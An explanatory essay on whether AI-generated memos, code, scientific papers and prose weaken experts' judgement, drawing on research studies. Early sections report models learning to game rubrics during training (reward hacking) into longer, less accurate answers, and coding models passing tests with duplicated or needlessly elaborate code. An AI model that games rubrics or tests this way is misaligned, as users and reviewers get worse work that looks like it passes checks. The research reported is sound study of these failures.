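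This can favour a worse document. For example, a firm of forty people might have to decide by Friday whether to renew a $12,000 contract for scheduling software. One employee points out in half a page that only three people opened the software last quarter and that the firm already pays for a calendar that does the same job. The employee recommends cancelling and adds that the three users will need an hour's help. Another employee submits a seven-page memo, written with AI, recommending a one-year renewal without mentioning how many people use the software.

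Here is how the two memos would score on a plausible ten-item rubric:

| Rubric item | Seven-page memo | Half-page memo |
|---|---|---|
| States the decision to make | 1 | 1 |
| Explains the background | 1 | 0 |
| Compares at least three options | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the cost | 1 | 1 |
| Includes a table of risks | 1 | 0 |
| Identifies who is affected | 1 | 1 |
| Sets out a timeline | 1 | 0 |
| Proposes measures of success | 1 | 0 |
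| Makes a recommendation | 1 | 1 |
| Says how many people use the software | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** |

The half-page memo is more useful, because the number of users is almost enough to answer the question. Yet its author could double its score by adding the five missing sections, none of which the manager needs. Shortening it would never raise the score. A model trained on rubrics like this one has the same incentive to add sections. Software tests can have a similar effect, since a program that passes them all may earn full credit even if much of its code is redundant.

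Adjusting the rubric helps less than one might expect. The short memo would win only if the last item counted for more than five times as much as each of the others. An extra point for staying within one page would still leave the long memo ahead by 9 to 6. The underlying problem, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes, is that an answer can make up for missing a critical item by meeting easier ones. Someone writing a general rubric for memos also can't know that the number of users will be the critical fact in this case.

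Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found much the same thing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model on more than 12,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. Three stronger AI models from different companies then compared its answers with the original model's. These judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

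On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost almost three for conciseness and about one each for relevance, factual correctness and overall quality. They were longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight in their sample went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided some fault. They argue that listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. Rubrics by human experts may be imbalanced in the same way, though less so. In HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, about 76% of the weight went to things an answer should include.

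Matters got worse when Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker checking model in another medical run. All three judges rejected 39% of the items it had newly credited early in training, and 65% by the end. A common mistake was to accept a two-part item when the answer met only one part. A hurried manager could make the same mistake with a memo that has a table of risks but no plan for dealing with them.

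These results come from medical and scientific questions, and AI models judged the answers. The judges may share blind spots, but if they had simply favoured long answers, they should have preferred the trained model even without the rubric. The balance of the rubrics correlated with the drop in quality, but the researchers did not test whether better-balanced rubrics would have prevented the decline. The experiment shows that rubric training can make answers longer and worse. It does not show how much this training contributes to the memos people receive at work, because the researchers did not train the model to write office documents.

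Developers can reduce the problem in several ways. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some rubric items at random during training, so that the model can't keep aiming at the same list. *RubricArmor* (October 2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts, but notes that models still learn to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while their answers get worse overall. Users can also ask for half a page, although a shorter memo may still leave out the number of users.

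### Confidence, deadlines and having to explain a decision

The seven-page memo does harm only if the manager accepts it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, examines when people think critically about AI output. In the study, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more, according to Nordqvist's summary of the main result in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (2026).

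This survey recorded what people said about themselves at one time, so it can't show that AI made anyone think less or that their judgement declined. People may trust AI most with easy tasks that don't need much thought. Some of the change may also have been in the kind of thinking they did. According to Choudhuri and colleagues, Lee's participants described a shift towards checking AI output, combining it with other material and overseeing the work.

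Experts have good reason to trust themselves, and the result about self-confidence suggests that this may protect them. That protection could weaken if heavy use of AI makes people doubt their abilities. In a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers by the software company GoTo and a research firm, half said they relied on AI too much and 39% said this reliance was making them less intelligent (Fortune, 2026). These answers are not evidence of an actual loss, but if Lee's pattern holds over time, people who come to doubt themselves may also question AI less, whether or not their skills have changed.

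In an August 2026 paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, Lindebaum and colleagues proposed an explanation of how managers' judgement could decline. The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements of managers. It focuses on "managerial phronesis", the authors' term for the practical wisdom managers use to decide what matters in a particular situation. According to the University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, managers develop this wisdom through experience, reflection and dealing with people.

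The decline in their model begins with time pressure. A manager with a deadline asks AI for a recommendation and gets one immediately, so she doesn't gather information herself or ask colleagues who might disagree. Each shortcut removes a chance to learn how such problems turn out, and after enough of them she may be less able to reach a sound view by herself. Lindebaum told Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, that managers take such shortcuts when they consult a chatbot instead of brainstorming with colleagues or talking to the people who have a problem.

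A manager deciding whether to renew the scheduling software could miss how many people use it. If she asks an AI to summarise the seven-page memo, the summary won't include the number of users, because the memo doesn't. Asking around the office would give her the number and improve this decision, and it might also teach her to ask about use before she renews anything else.

Surveys offer some support for the model's first step. In the 47-country survey that the University of Melbourne describes, half the employees said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. Nobody has yet shown the later steps, in which managers' judgement gets worse as a result.

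Lindebaum and colleagues also describe how AI could improve a manager's judgement. If she knows she will have to justify a decision to colleagues, customers or a regulator, she has a reason to question the AI's answer and compare it with what she has seen herself. AI can then suggest alternatives or expose an assumption she had not noticed. Nordqvist points out that routinely clicking an approval button offers little of this protection if the manager can't say what evidence she checked.

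This part of the model also needs testing. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, payment and feedback did not stop wrong advice from misleading people. Pete Dusché, a leadership consultant who reviewed the paper for Dunham's article, warned against treating time pressure and accountability as opposites, because they can occur together. A manager, for example, may face severe time pressure and still have to defend her decisions.

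Having to defend a decision could even make over-built documents more attractive. If the manager's own boss checks for background, options, risks and a timeline, the seven-page memo is easier to defend than the half page, and she can ask AI to write the defence too. A boss who asked how many people used the software, and expected her to know, would protect her better.

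## AI-written code that passes its tests, and the engineers who review it

Programmers, unlike memo writers, can check their work by running it. Before a change goes into a product, automated tests run the code on chosen examples and compare the results with the right answers. Usually a colleague also reads the proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to accept it.

Tests check only what the code does. Code can pass all of them and still repeat something the program already contains, or be structured so that the next small change takes a week. The people who maintain the program have to deal with these faults later unless a reviewer catches them first, which requires reading the code and knowing the program around it.

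### Four copies of one function

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 21 small programs to test whether AI leaves code easy to change. In one, a function named "add" returns the sum of two numbers. The programs are in C++, where a function normally has to state the type of number it accepts. The AI had to make "add" work for ordinary whole numbers, then for two types of decimal number, and then for very large whole numbers.

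Most of the AI systems wrote another copy of the function for each type, ending up with four copies that differed only in the type they named. A C++ programmer can instead write the function once and leave the type open, so that it works for all four types and others added later. Both solutions return correct sums and pass every test, so the researchers could tell them apart only with a second, hidden check on the code's structure.

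Four one-line copies do little harm while they only add numbers. But if the team later wants an error message whenever a sum is too large to store, a programmer has to make the change four times instead of once. If she misses a copy, the program will go wrong only for that type of number, and people might not notice for months. Zhu and colleagues point out that an AI that has started making copies may continue, because each new request builds on the code it left last time.

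The paper's text gives the number of AI systems that wrote copies as 17 of 23, but one of its tables gives 13. Across all 21 programs, 13.3% of attempts passed the tests but failed the structural check, while 36.2% passed both. So more than a quarter of the attempts that passed the tests were poorly structured.

That share could be lower in everyday work, because the researchers designed each program to offer a tempting shortcut. Their structural checks also look for particular patterns and might fail a reasonable alternative. In the "add" example, the AI could have seen that all four types would be needed, because other parts of the program were already calling the function with them. Without those calls, some programmers would consider a general function over-engineering.

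A reviewer can easily miss this kind of fault. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the AI had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same warning either way. But if somebody later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would be saved.

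### Whether later changes get harder

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how AI-written code affects later work. They took 1,377 tasks from real software projects, emptied some of the functions and had an AI agent rewrite them. They kept only the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. The agent then had to complete the next task twice, starting once from the AI-written code and once from the original human code.

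They tested this with four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5) on four collections of tasks. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the agents solved fewer tasks when they built on AI code. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7, from 45.2% to 32.0%. In the other four comparisons, the agents did as well or better with AI code. GPT-5 solved 3.1 percentage points more on one collection, and Claude solved 6.2 points more on another, which had only 16 comparable tasks, so Claude's gain was a single task.

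The AI's changes to input checking and error handling predicted the difference better than the usual measures of the original code's length and complexity, which did not explain it. For example, an agent might add a check that rejects input the original accepted, or return an empty value where the original would have reported an error. A reviewer could mistake either change for extra care.

The study provides no direct evidence about human maintainers, because AI agents did all the later work. It may also favour the human code, because the tests for each follow-up task came from the project's real history, in which people had built on the human version. An AI version that differed in some harmless way could therefore fail them.

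AI-written code looks better in records from real projects. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) followed 508 files created by AI agents and 508 created by people, from the same 100 projects, for at least six months. In the first month, people and agents changed the AI files about half as often as the human ones, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. The changes to AI files were also smaller. A smaller share of them fixed bugs (11.7%, compared with 16.8% for human files), and a larger share added features.

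AI code should have needed more repairs than this if it were causing serious trouble soon after release. But Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid editing code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may hardly be used. Developers may also give AI the less important files. Human developers made 83% of the changes to the AI files, so any burden these files create falls mostly on people.

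The two studies' findings are compatible because Sawada and colleagues counted how often anyone changed a file, while Patel and colleagues measured how often a change succeeded. Duplicated code might need few repairs for six months and still be awkward to extend in its third year, but neither study lasted long enough to test this.

### Over-engineering in newer models

Models have improved quickly, so these faults might disappear before they affect anyone's judgement. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured unneeded code most directly. Fifteen models wrote programs and then extended their own work over three to eight rounds. After each round, the researchers calculated the share of lines that were duplicates or matched a list of wasteful patterns.

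This share rose in about three-quarters of the runs, and was 2.3 times as high as in 473 Python projects by human programmers. Instructions to write clean code cut the share by up to a third at the start, but the code then got worse just as fast. The comparison with people may be somewhat unfair. The researchers based their list of wasteful patterns partly on examples they had seen, including code by AI agents, so it may miss ways that people waste lines.

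The differences between models are more reliable, because the same list applied to all of them. GPT-5.5 had the lowest share of wasteful lines, at 32%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 33%. The other models ranged from 41% to 51%. Claude Opus's share rose from 43% in version 4.5 to 48% in version 4.7, so newer models were not always less wasteful.

All of these models are now some way behind the best. The newest results come from *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a set of 60 tasks from Surge AI, which supplies training data. Very experienced engineers wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, and more than half of the criteria that decide whether an attempt passes are about something other than whether the code works. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, compared with 32.2% for Fable 5.1 and 31.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

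One task shows that a recent model can still build far more than a user needs. A user of a charity app asked for a way to split a donation between several organisations. The app could already do this, and Claude Opus 5.5 came across the relevant code while working, but it still built a second system with a new interface and database structure. It also wrote tests for the new system, 267 of which passed. A good engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed. The passing tests would reassure a reviewer who did not know about that feature, but they do not test whether anyone needed a second one.

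Heiner and colleagues don't report a separate score for over-engineering, and the overall score reflects it only slightly. Of the 374 criteria that can fail an attempt, 14 concern what they call practical judgement, which includes reusing what exists and avoiding needless complexity. Those 14 appear in only seven of the 60 tasks, so Fable 5.2 could have scored 20 points higher than its predecessor without becoming any less likely to over-engineer. The tasks are also deliberately hard, since each began with something a leading model had got wrong. A 52% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that half of Fable 5.2's everyday work is poor.

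FrontierCode checks that a change touches only what it needs to, but again as one part of a combined score. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 34.3% on the 100 harder tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0. Heiner and colleagues say the new version gives more weight to thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a model should infer. Like the rubrics that reward longer memos, this could encourage models to add too much unless the penalties for unneeded work are strong enough.

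### Reviewers who seldom sounded unhappy

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) checks real pull requests by AI agents and by people for duplicated code, and examines how reviewers responded.

Researchers measured duplication in 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI. They used a model trained on code to turn every function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar jobs got similar lists even if their code looked different. They then compared each new function, excluding any that had only been moved or renamed, with every function already in the project. Each pull request was scored on its closest match, with higher scores for closer matches. AI pull requests averaged 0.29 and human ones 0.15.

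More ordinary measures, such as the number of lines added, hardly differed. The gap in duplication is large, but it comes from one project, and the method may exaggerate it. A pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances of a close match, so it will tend to score higher than one that adds a single function. The paper reports no adjustment for this.

To study reviewers' reactions, the researchers used a larger set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects and a second program that labelled the emotion in each human comment. Most comments were neutral, whether a person or an AI had written the code. Comments on AI pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than those on human pull requests, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues conclude that AI code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less watchful, so duplicate code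 builds up unnoticed.

If they are right, reviewers are missing faults that take judgement to find. A duplicate looks fine by itself and tests don't detect it, so a reviewer will recognise it only if she remembers or looks for the code it repeats. She also has to decide, again without help from tests, whether the duplication matters, because there are sometimes good reasons to keep two similar functions separate.

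But the study doesn't show that reviewers missed the duplicates. It measured duplication in one project and emotion across many, and didn't test whether reviewers were happier with the pull requests that had the most duplication. Reviewers can also be polite when they reject a pull request, and they may see little point in getting angry with a bot. The program that labelled their emotions was trained on general English, so it may have mislabelled technical remarks.

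Even firm evidence that reviewers overlooked duplicates would not show that their judgement had declined, because nobody knows how many the same people caught five years ago. They may never have been good at spotting duplicates, or they may have had too many pull requests to read.

### What engineers say about their own work

Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people who program with AI, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements about their work from 1 to 5, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. The statement about having control over the code's design averaged 3.38 with AI and 4.54 without. Respondents also said that with AI they focused less deeply and more often lost track of what a piece of code was for. Their ratings for writing, restructuring and fixing code hardly differed.

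People also said that with AI they spent less time breaking large problems into parts and reviewing colleagues' code. These differences were smaller but may matter more for judgement, because an engineer who does less of both gets less practice at deciding how many parts a design needs. She might get some of that practice back by reading the AI's code.

The average gap between the two sets of ratings was 0.64 points among people with at least five years' experience and 0.10 among those with less. Experienced programmers may lose more control when they work with AI, or they may have more to compare it with, since most of the less experienced group had programmed without AI for two years at most. Participants gave all these ratings from memory, and only 14 of them were in the less experienced group. Having less control also doesn't necessarily mean having less skill. Even with AI, the average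 rating for control was above the midpoint of the scale.

One senior engineer's change of mind illustrates how engineers can lose control of AI-written code. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Cal Newport quotes a Silicon Valley engineer who wrote to him in January, enthusiastic about Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The engineer had stopped using his usual programming tools and guessed that a week's task now took two days. Some months later he wrote again to say that features he had built with the agent had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He said he had never had such quality problems before.

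He knew he ought to review the agent's code carefully. But he found it hard to understand code he hadn't written, and with everyone trying to work ten times faster, it was "easy to just blow it off". He has gone back to writing most of his code by hand, and uses AI for narrow or tedious jobs such as tests. He describes making less effort under pressure. He doesn't say he had lost the ability to recognise bad code, and he could evidently still write good code himself.

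One of Newport's readers, a former manager who had returned to programming, used AI to fix a difficult bug and spent several days checking the result. The fix passed a strict review by colleagues, but a week later the reader could barely explain it to a manager. Similarly, programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who left the coding to AI understood it less well afterwards. Newport's reader admitted to being rusty before starting, so AI may not have caused any loss of skill. Still, even after careful checking, the reader did not understand the code well enough to be a good judge of the next change to it.

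Other readers disagreed. One had been building programs with Claude Code since the start of the year, and also used AI to review and test the code. This reader said the programs all ran well, but worked mostly on new projects, where there is little existing code to duplicate or break. A developer of complicated insurance software said they had to redo most of the tasks they gave to AI.

404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* describes developers who feel they are losing their ability to do their jobs. A designer at a technology company told the reporter that there was "no way to evaluate whether that much code is well-written or secure". This complaint is about the volume of code, and it would be true however good the reviewers were. The people in the article are anonymous, and many had to use AI, so they probably aren't typical.

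### Experienced developers who keep control

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports much less sign of carelessness. The title refers to "vibe coding", or trusting AI code without reading it carefully. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers work with AI agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years' professional experience, and those surveyed averaged almost 13 years.

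Eleven of the 13 developers were building something new, and all 11 controlled its design by writing the plan themselves or revising the AI's. Nine developers, all working in areas they knew well, read every change the agent made. Three others were working in unfamiliar areas and did not always read the code, but they watched what the agent did and stepped in when they disagreed, for instance to stop it installing extra software. Survey respondents said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. One complained that most agents write "messy and unnecessarily long code" unless they get enough instructions.

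These developers could still see when code was too long, and they had a way of preventing it. The survey is more convincing on this point because the researchers recruited people through AI-related projects, and those people had little reason to criticize AI. But people are likely to be more careful when a researcher is watching, and a single session can't show whether the developers will still read every change after two more years. Nobody checked how many faults the developers missed.

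Newport's engineer might have looked just as careful in his first week with an agent. Reviewing has also become more demanding since 2025, because agents now take on longer tasks and produce more code at a time. A reviewer can practically read every change when an agent alters forty lines, but this is much less practical when it delivers a second donation system with hundreds of tests.

The developers in the study had also chosen the task and shaped the plan, so they knew what the code was for before they read it. Many reviewers lack this advantage. An engineer who receives a colleague's AI-written pull request has only the finished change. She has to know the app well to notice that it can already split donations, and she will know it less well if AI wrote most of it and nobody on the team has read it closely.

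## Scientific papers: when polished writing stops signalling good research

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference usually asks a few experts to judge whether it is good enough. These reviewers can seldom repeat the research, so they look for signs of how much care went into it. Good writing used to be one such sign.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) to find out whether writing is still a useful sign of good research. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from the archives arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

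### Guessing who used AI

The researchers had to infer from the wording whether an author had used AI. They took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. The rewrites used some words more often than people do and others less often. They then compared each newer abstract with both sets to estimate how much of it AI had written or altered, and counted the paper as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 10%.

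This method misses authors who edit AI text heavily or use AI only in other parts of the paper. Using it to accuse a particular scientist would be unfair, but such errors matter less when comparing thousands of papers.

Scientists posted more papers after their first AI-assisted one, compared with similar scientists who had none. Kusumegi and colleagues left out papers about AI, a field that was growing quickly anyway, and estimated increases of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. They also used names and institutions to guess who was a native English speaker. The increases ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This pattern is consistent with AI saving the most time for people writing in a second language.

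This increase gives reviewers more to read, but AI may not have caused all of it. Scientists may start using AI because they already have several papers to finish, and the detector is more likely to flag scientists as AI users if they post more papers.

### The reversal

The researchers scored each abstract's complexity with a standard formula based on average word and sentence length. Word length affects the score most. Raising the average from 1.8 syllables per word to 2.0 adds about 17 points, while adding five words to every sentence adds only about 5. Writing "utilisation" instead of "use" therefore raises the complexity score, though few editors would consider it better writing.

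The researchers measured quality by checking whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by mid-2024. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared with promotional language, and it was much weaker for sentence length alone.

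Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. It is also possible that the most complex AI-assisted abstracts came from authors who left most of the writing to AI and checked little of it. The complexity would then be a sign of carelessness that may have affected the research too.

Publication is a rough measure of quality. A preprint posted in spring 2024 had little time to be published by June, although the pattern held when Kusumegi and colleagues compared papers from the same month and field. They also missed some publications, since five of the 50 seemingly unpublished SSRN preprints they looked up had been published. Publication also depends partly on luck. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which a paper's acceptance depended heavily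 on which reviewers it got.

A bigger difficulty is that publication depends on the reviewers' own verdicts. If complex AI prose had been misleading them, these papers should have been published more often. They were published less often, which suggests that reviewers as a group were not misled. Alternatively, reviewers may have recognised words typical of AI writing and marked papers down for them, regardless of the quality of the research.

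The researchers repeated the analysis with 28,000 reviews of 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, in 2024, and found the same reversal in the reviewers' scores. This check included rejected papers and avoided publication delays, but it still relied on reviewers' opinions. Only an independent measure, such as whether other scientists could reproduce the results, would show how often reviewers were right.

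### A skilled reviewer with an unreliable cue

An expert who uses good prose as a shortcut for judging research can become less accurate without changing how she judges. Suppose a reviewer has 100 papers, half of them good, and accepts only the well-written ones. Before AI, 35 of the 50 good papers are well written, and so are 15 of the 50 poor ones, so she is right about 70 papers. Then AI polishes most papers, so that 45 good ones and 45 poor ones read well. She is now right about only 50, no better than tossing a coin. If poor papers become more likely than good ones to be well written, she will be wrong more often than right.

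Real reviewers look at more than the prose, so the effect on them would be smaller. But this reviewer has not lost a skill, reduced her effort or lowered her standard.

A reviewer who relies on polished writing as a sign of good research could easily seem to be losing her judgement when that sign stops being reliable. A conference that compared her record in 2020 with her record in 2026 would find more mistakes in 2026, and if she had started using AI in the meantime, people might well blame that. The conference could check by asking her to review papers written before ChatGPT. If her only problem is that polish no longer signals quality, she should judge those papers as well as ever. More practice at judging papers by their polish would not help her with new ones, so she would have to stop relying on it and spend more time on the methods and results.

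Bad writing can mislead reviewers too. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. The proof came with a computer-checked version. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. Her first reaction was that the paper was "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help. According to Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, and a colleague asked Claude for a clearer version of this proof and got one. A reviewer who took bad prose as a sign of bad mathematics would have rejected one of the most important results in the field.

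### Reviewers who use AI

Many reviewers now use AI themselves. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three AI conferences, using a similar method to detect AI use. At the latest ICLR in the study, more than a quarter of the reviews showed substantial AI use.

ICLR reviewers who used AI gave weak papers higher scores. When one reviewer had given a paper 3 or less on the 1-to-10 scale used at the time, its other reviewers scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher if they had used AI than if they had not. The gap disappeared for better papers. AI-assisted reviews also matched the final decision slightly less often, 73.8% of the time compared with 77.7% for other reviews.

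The researchers then had GPT-4o review papers by itself. It gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whether they were good or bad. Reviewers who used AI were much better at telling good papers from bad, so they had evidently not left the whole decision to the AI.

These results are weak evidence that AI makes reviewers less discerning. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been busier, less expert or more lenient to begin with. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the same reviewers before and after they started using AI. The final decision is also a poor test of which reviewers were right, because it depends partly on their reviews.

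Area chairs, the senior researchers who recommend a decision after reading the reviews, seem to have kept their own judgement. About 49% of their reports at ICLR 2025 showed signs of AI. Given the same scores, the chairs who wrote those reports were somewhat more likely to accept a paper than chairs whose reports showed no AI use. But GPT-4o, deciding from the reviews alone, accepted only 19% of a sample of papers, of which the chairs had accepted 47%. If the chairs had been copying a model like GPT-4o, they would have been much stricter.

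The content of reviews may also be changing. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) reports that AI-assisted reviews at two conferences mentioned originality less often than other reviews did, with little sign that this affected the scores. Judging originality depends on a reviewer's taste more than judging most other qualities does. But a reviewer may have considered originality and let AI write a report that left it out.

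Reviewers' use of AI went further at ICLR 2026, where another detector classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 papers that had at least one such review and at least one with human input. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, choosing the one with the better score from reviews with human input would identify the accepted paper about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% using the AI scores. Area chairs may have ignored reviews that looked AI-written, which would widen this gap. The researchers also found that AI reviewers tend to score a paper higher after an AI has restyled its prose. A reviewer who relies on AI could therefore be judging papers by their polish again without knowing it.

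AI can also improve reviewing. AAAI, another AI conference, provided an AI review of each paper alongside the human ones for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey with 5,834 responses, in which people preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But Baumann and colleagues report that respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues found that AI reviews raised additional criticisms but were often generic and too positive. AI may be better at finding an error in a proof than at judging whether the proof is worth publishing.

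It may also matter whether people form their own opinion before using AI. In a randomised study at ICLR 2025, some reviewers received AI feedback after they had judged the paper and written their own reviews. About 27% of them made changes. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that the feedback usually improved the reviews and did not affect how many papers the conference accepted.

### Asking authors to explain their work

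Theoretical computer scientists have begun to look for better evidence of good research than the written paper. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and lists 1,665 for 2027. The organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. They also expect more mediocre papers, because newcomers who don't know STOC's standards may submit work that researchers in the field would usually have held back as not good enough.

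The new rules, which the organisers call experiments, limit each author to five submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers, make the papers public, and submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers may use AI too, though the organisers expect it to support their judgement, not replace it.

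A video is better evidence of understanding than a well-written introduction, but it isn't proof. An author can rehearse an explanation that AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. Reviewers also may not watch it. One video for each of the 1,665 papers would total 555 to 833 hours, and STOC does not require reviewers to watch any of them, though it lets them reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

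Even a perfect explanation would not show that a paper is good, since people can understand their own mediocre work. Reviewers still need taste to decide which results matter, and putting names on papers could make that harder. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that as prose becomes less informative, reviewers may rely more on an author's reputation and university, and STOC's reviewers can now see both. The organisers have practical reasons for showing names, including that authors should stand behind their work and that names make it easier to avoid reviewers with a conflict of interest.

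STOC's *Call for Papers* says the committee will still give substantial weight to clear writing and may reject an opaque paper without a full review. This is reasonable even if clear writing no longer shows that the research is good, because other researchers still have to read the paper. FOCS, a similar conference, is considering changes of its own, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting proposals through the *FOCS community survey* until January 2027.

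Universities face the same problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that several of the usual signs of a good researcher are becoming less useful. AI helps people write more papers, many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated, and authors will word their statements about AI use carefully once hiring committees rely on them. He quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Departments would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example by having them explain the research at a board (a chalk talk).

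Some of this is not new. Fortnow asks why it took AI to make departments put quality ahead of quantity. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts says that every hiring committee she has served on in Europe already asked candidates for three papers, though only one or two of the employers she applied to did.

The STOC rules and the hiring proposal are responses to papers that reveal less than they used to about the people who wrote them. They are not evidence that experts have become worse judges. A chalk talk should be harder to fake than a video, because the audience can ask what happens if one assumption is dropped, or why an obvious simpler method fails. But someone in the audience has to know the subject well enough to ask such questions and recognise a bad answer.

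## Literary writing: how trained readers judge AI prose

Prose is much of what readers judge in a story, whereas good prose in a scientific paper is at most a sign of good research. No test or experiment can confirm a reader's verdict on a story's prose. Studies of literary readers are therefore the most direct evidence on taste. But they compare trained readers with untrained ones and don't follow the same experts through years of using AI.

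### Fifty authors, imitated by people and by AI

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each author, the writers had twenty sample excerpts, a description of the style, and a summary of the passage's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

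Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. The 28 writers were the trained readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online.

The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and anything lower means readers preferred the human passages. For quality of writing, the ratio was 0.13 among trained readers (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28) and 1.82 among general readers (1.53 to 2.15). Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preferences for human writing as six- to eightfold, which overstates them. The ratio divides the odds that a reader picked the AI passage by the odds that a reader picked the human one, so it counts each choice twice. Trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, so they preferred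 human writing by closer to three to one. General readers chose the AI passage about 57% of the time.

Trained readers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance readers reached, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For quality, kappa was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. If two readers would agree on half the pairs by chance, those figures mean agreement on about 70% and 54% of pairs.

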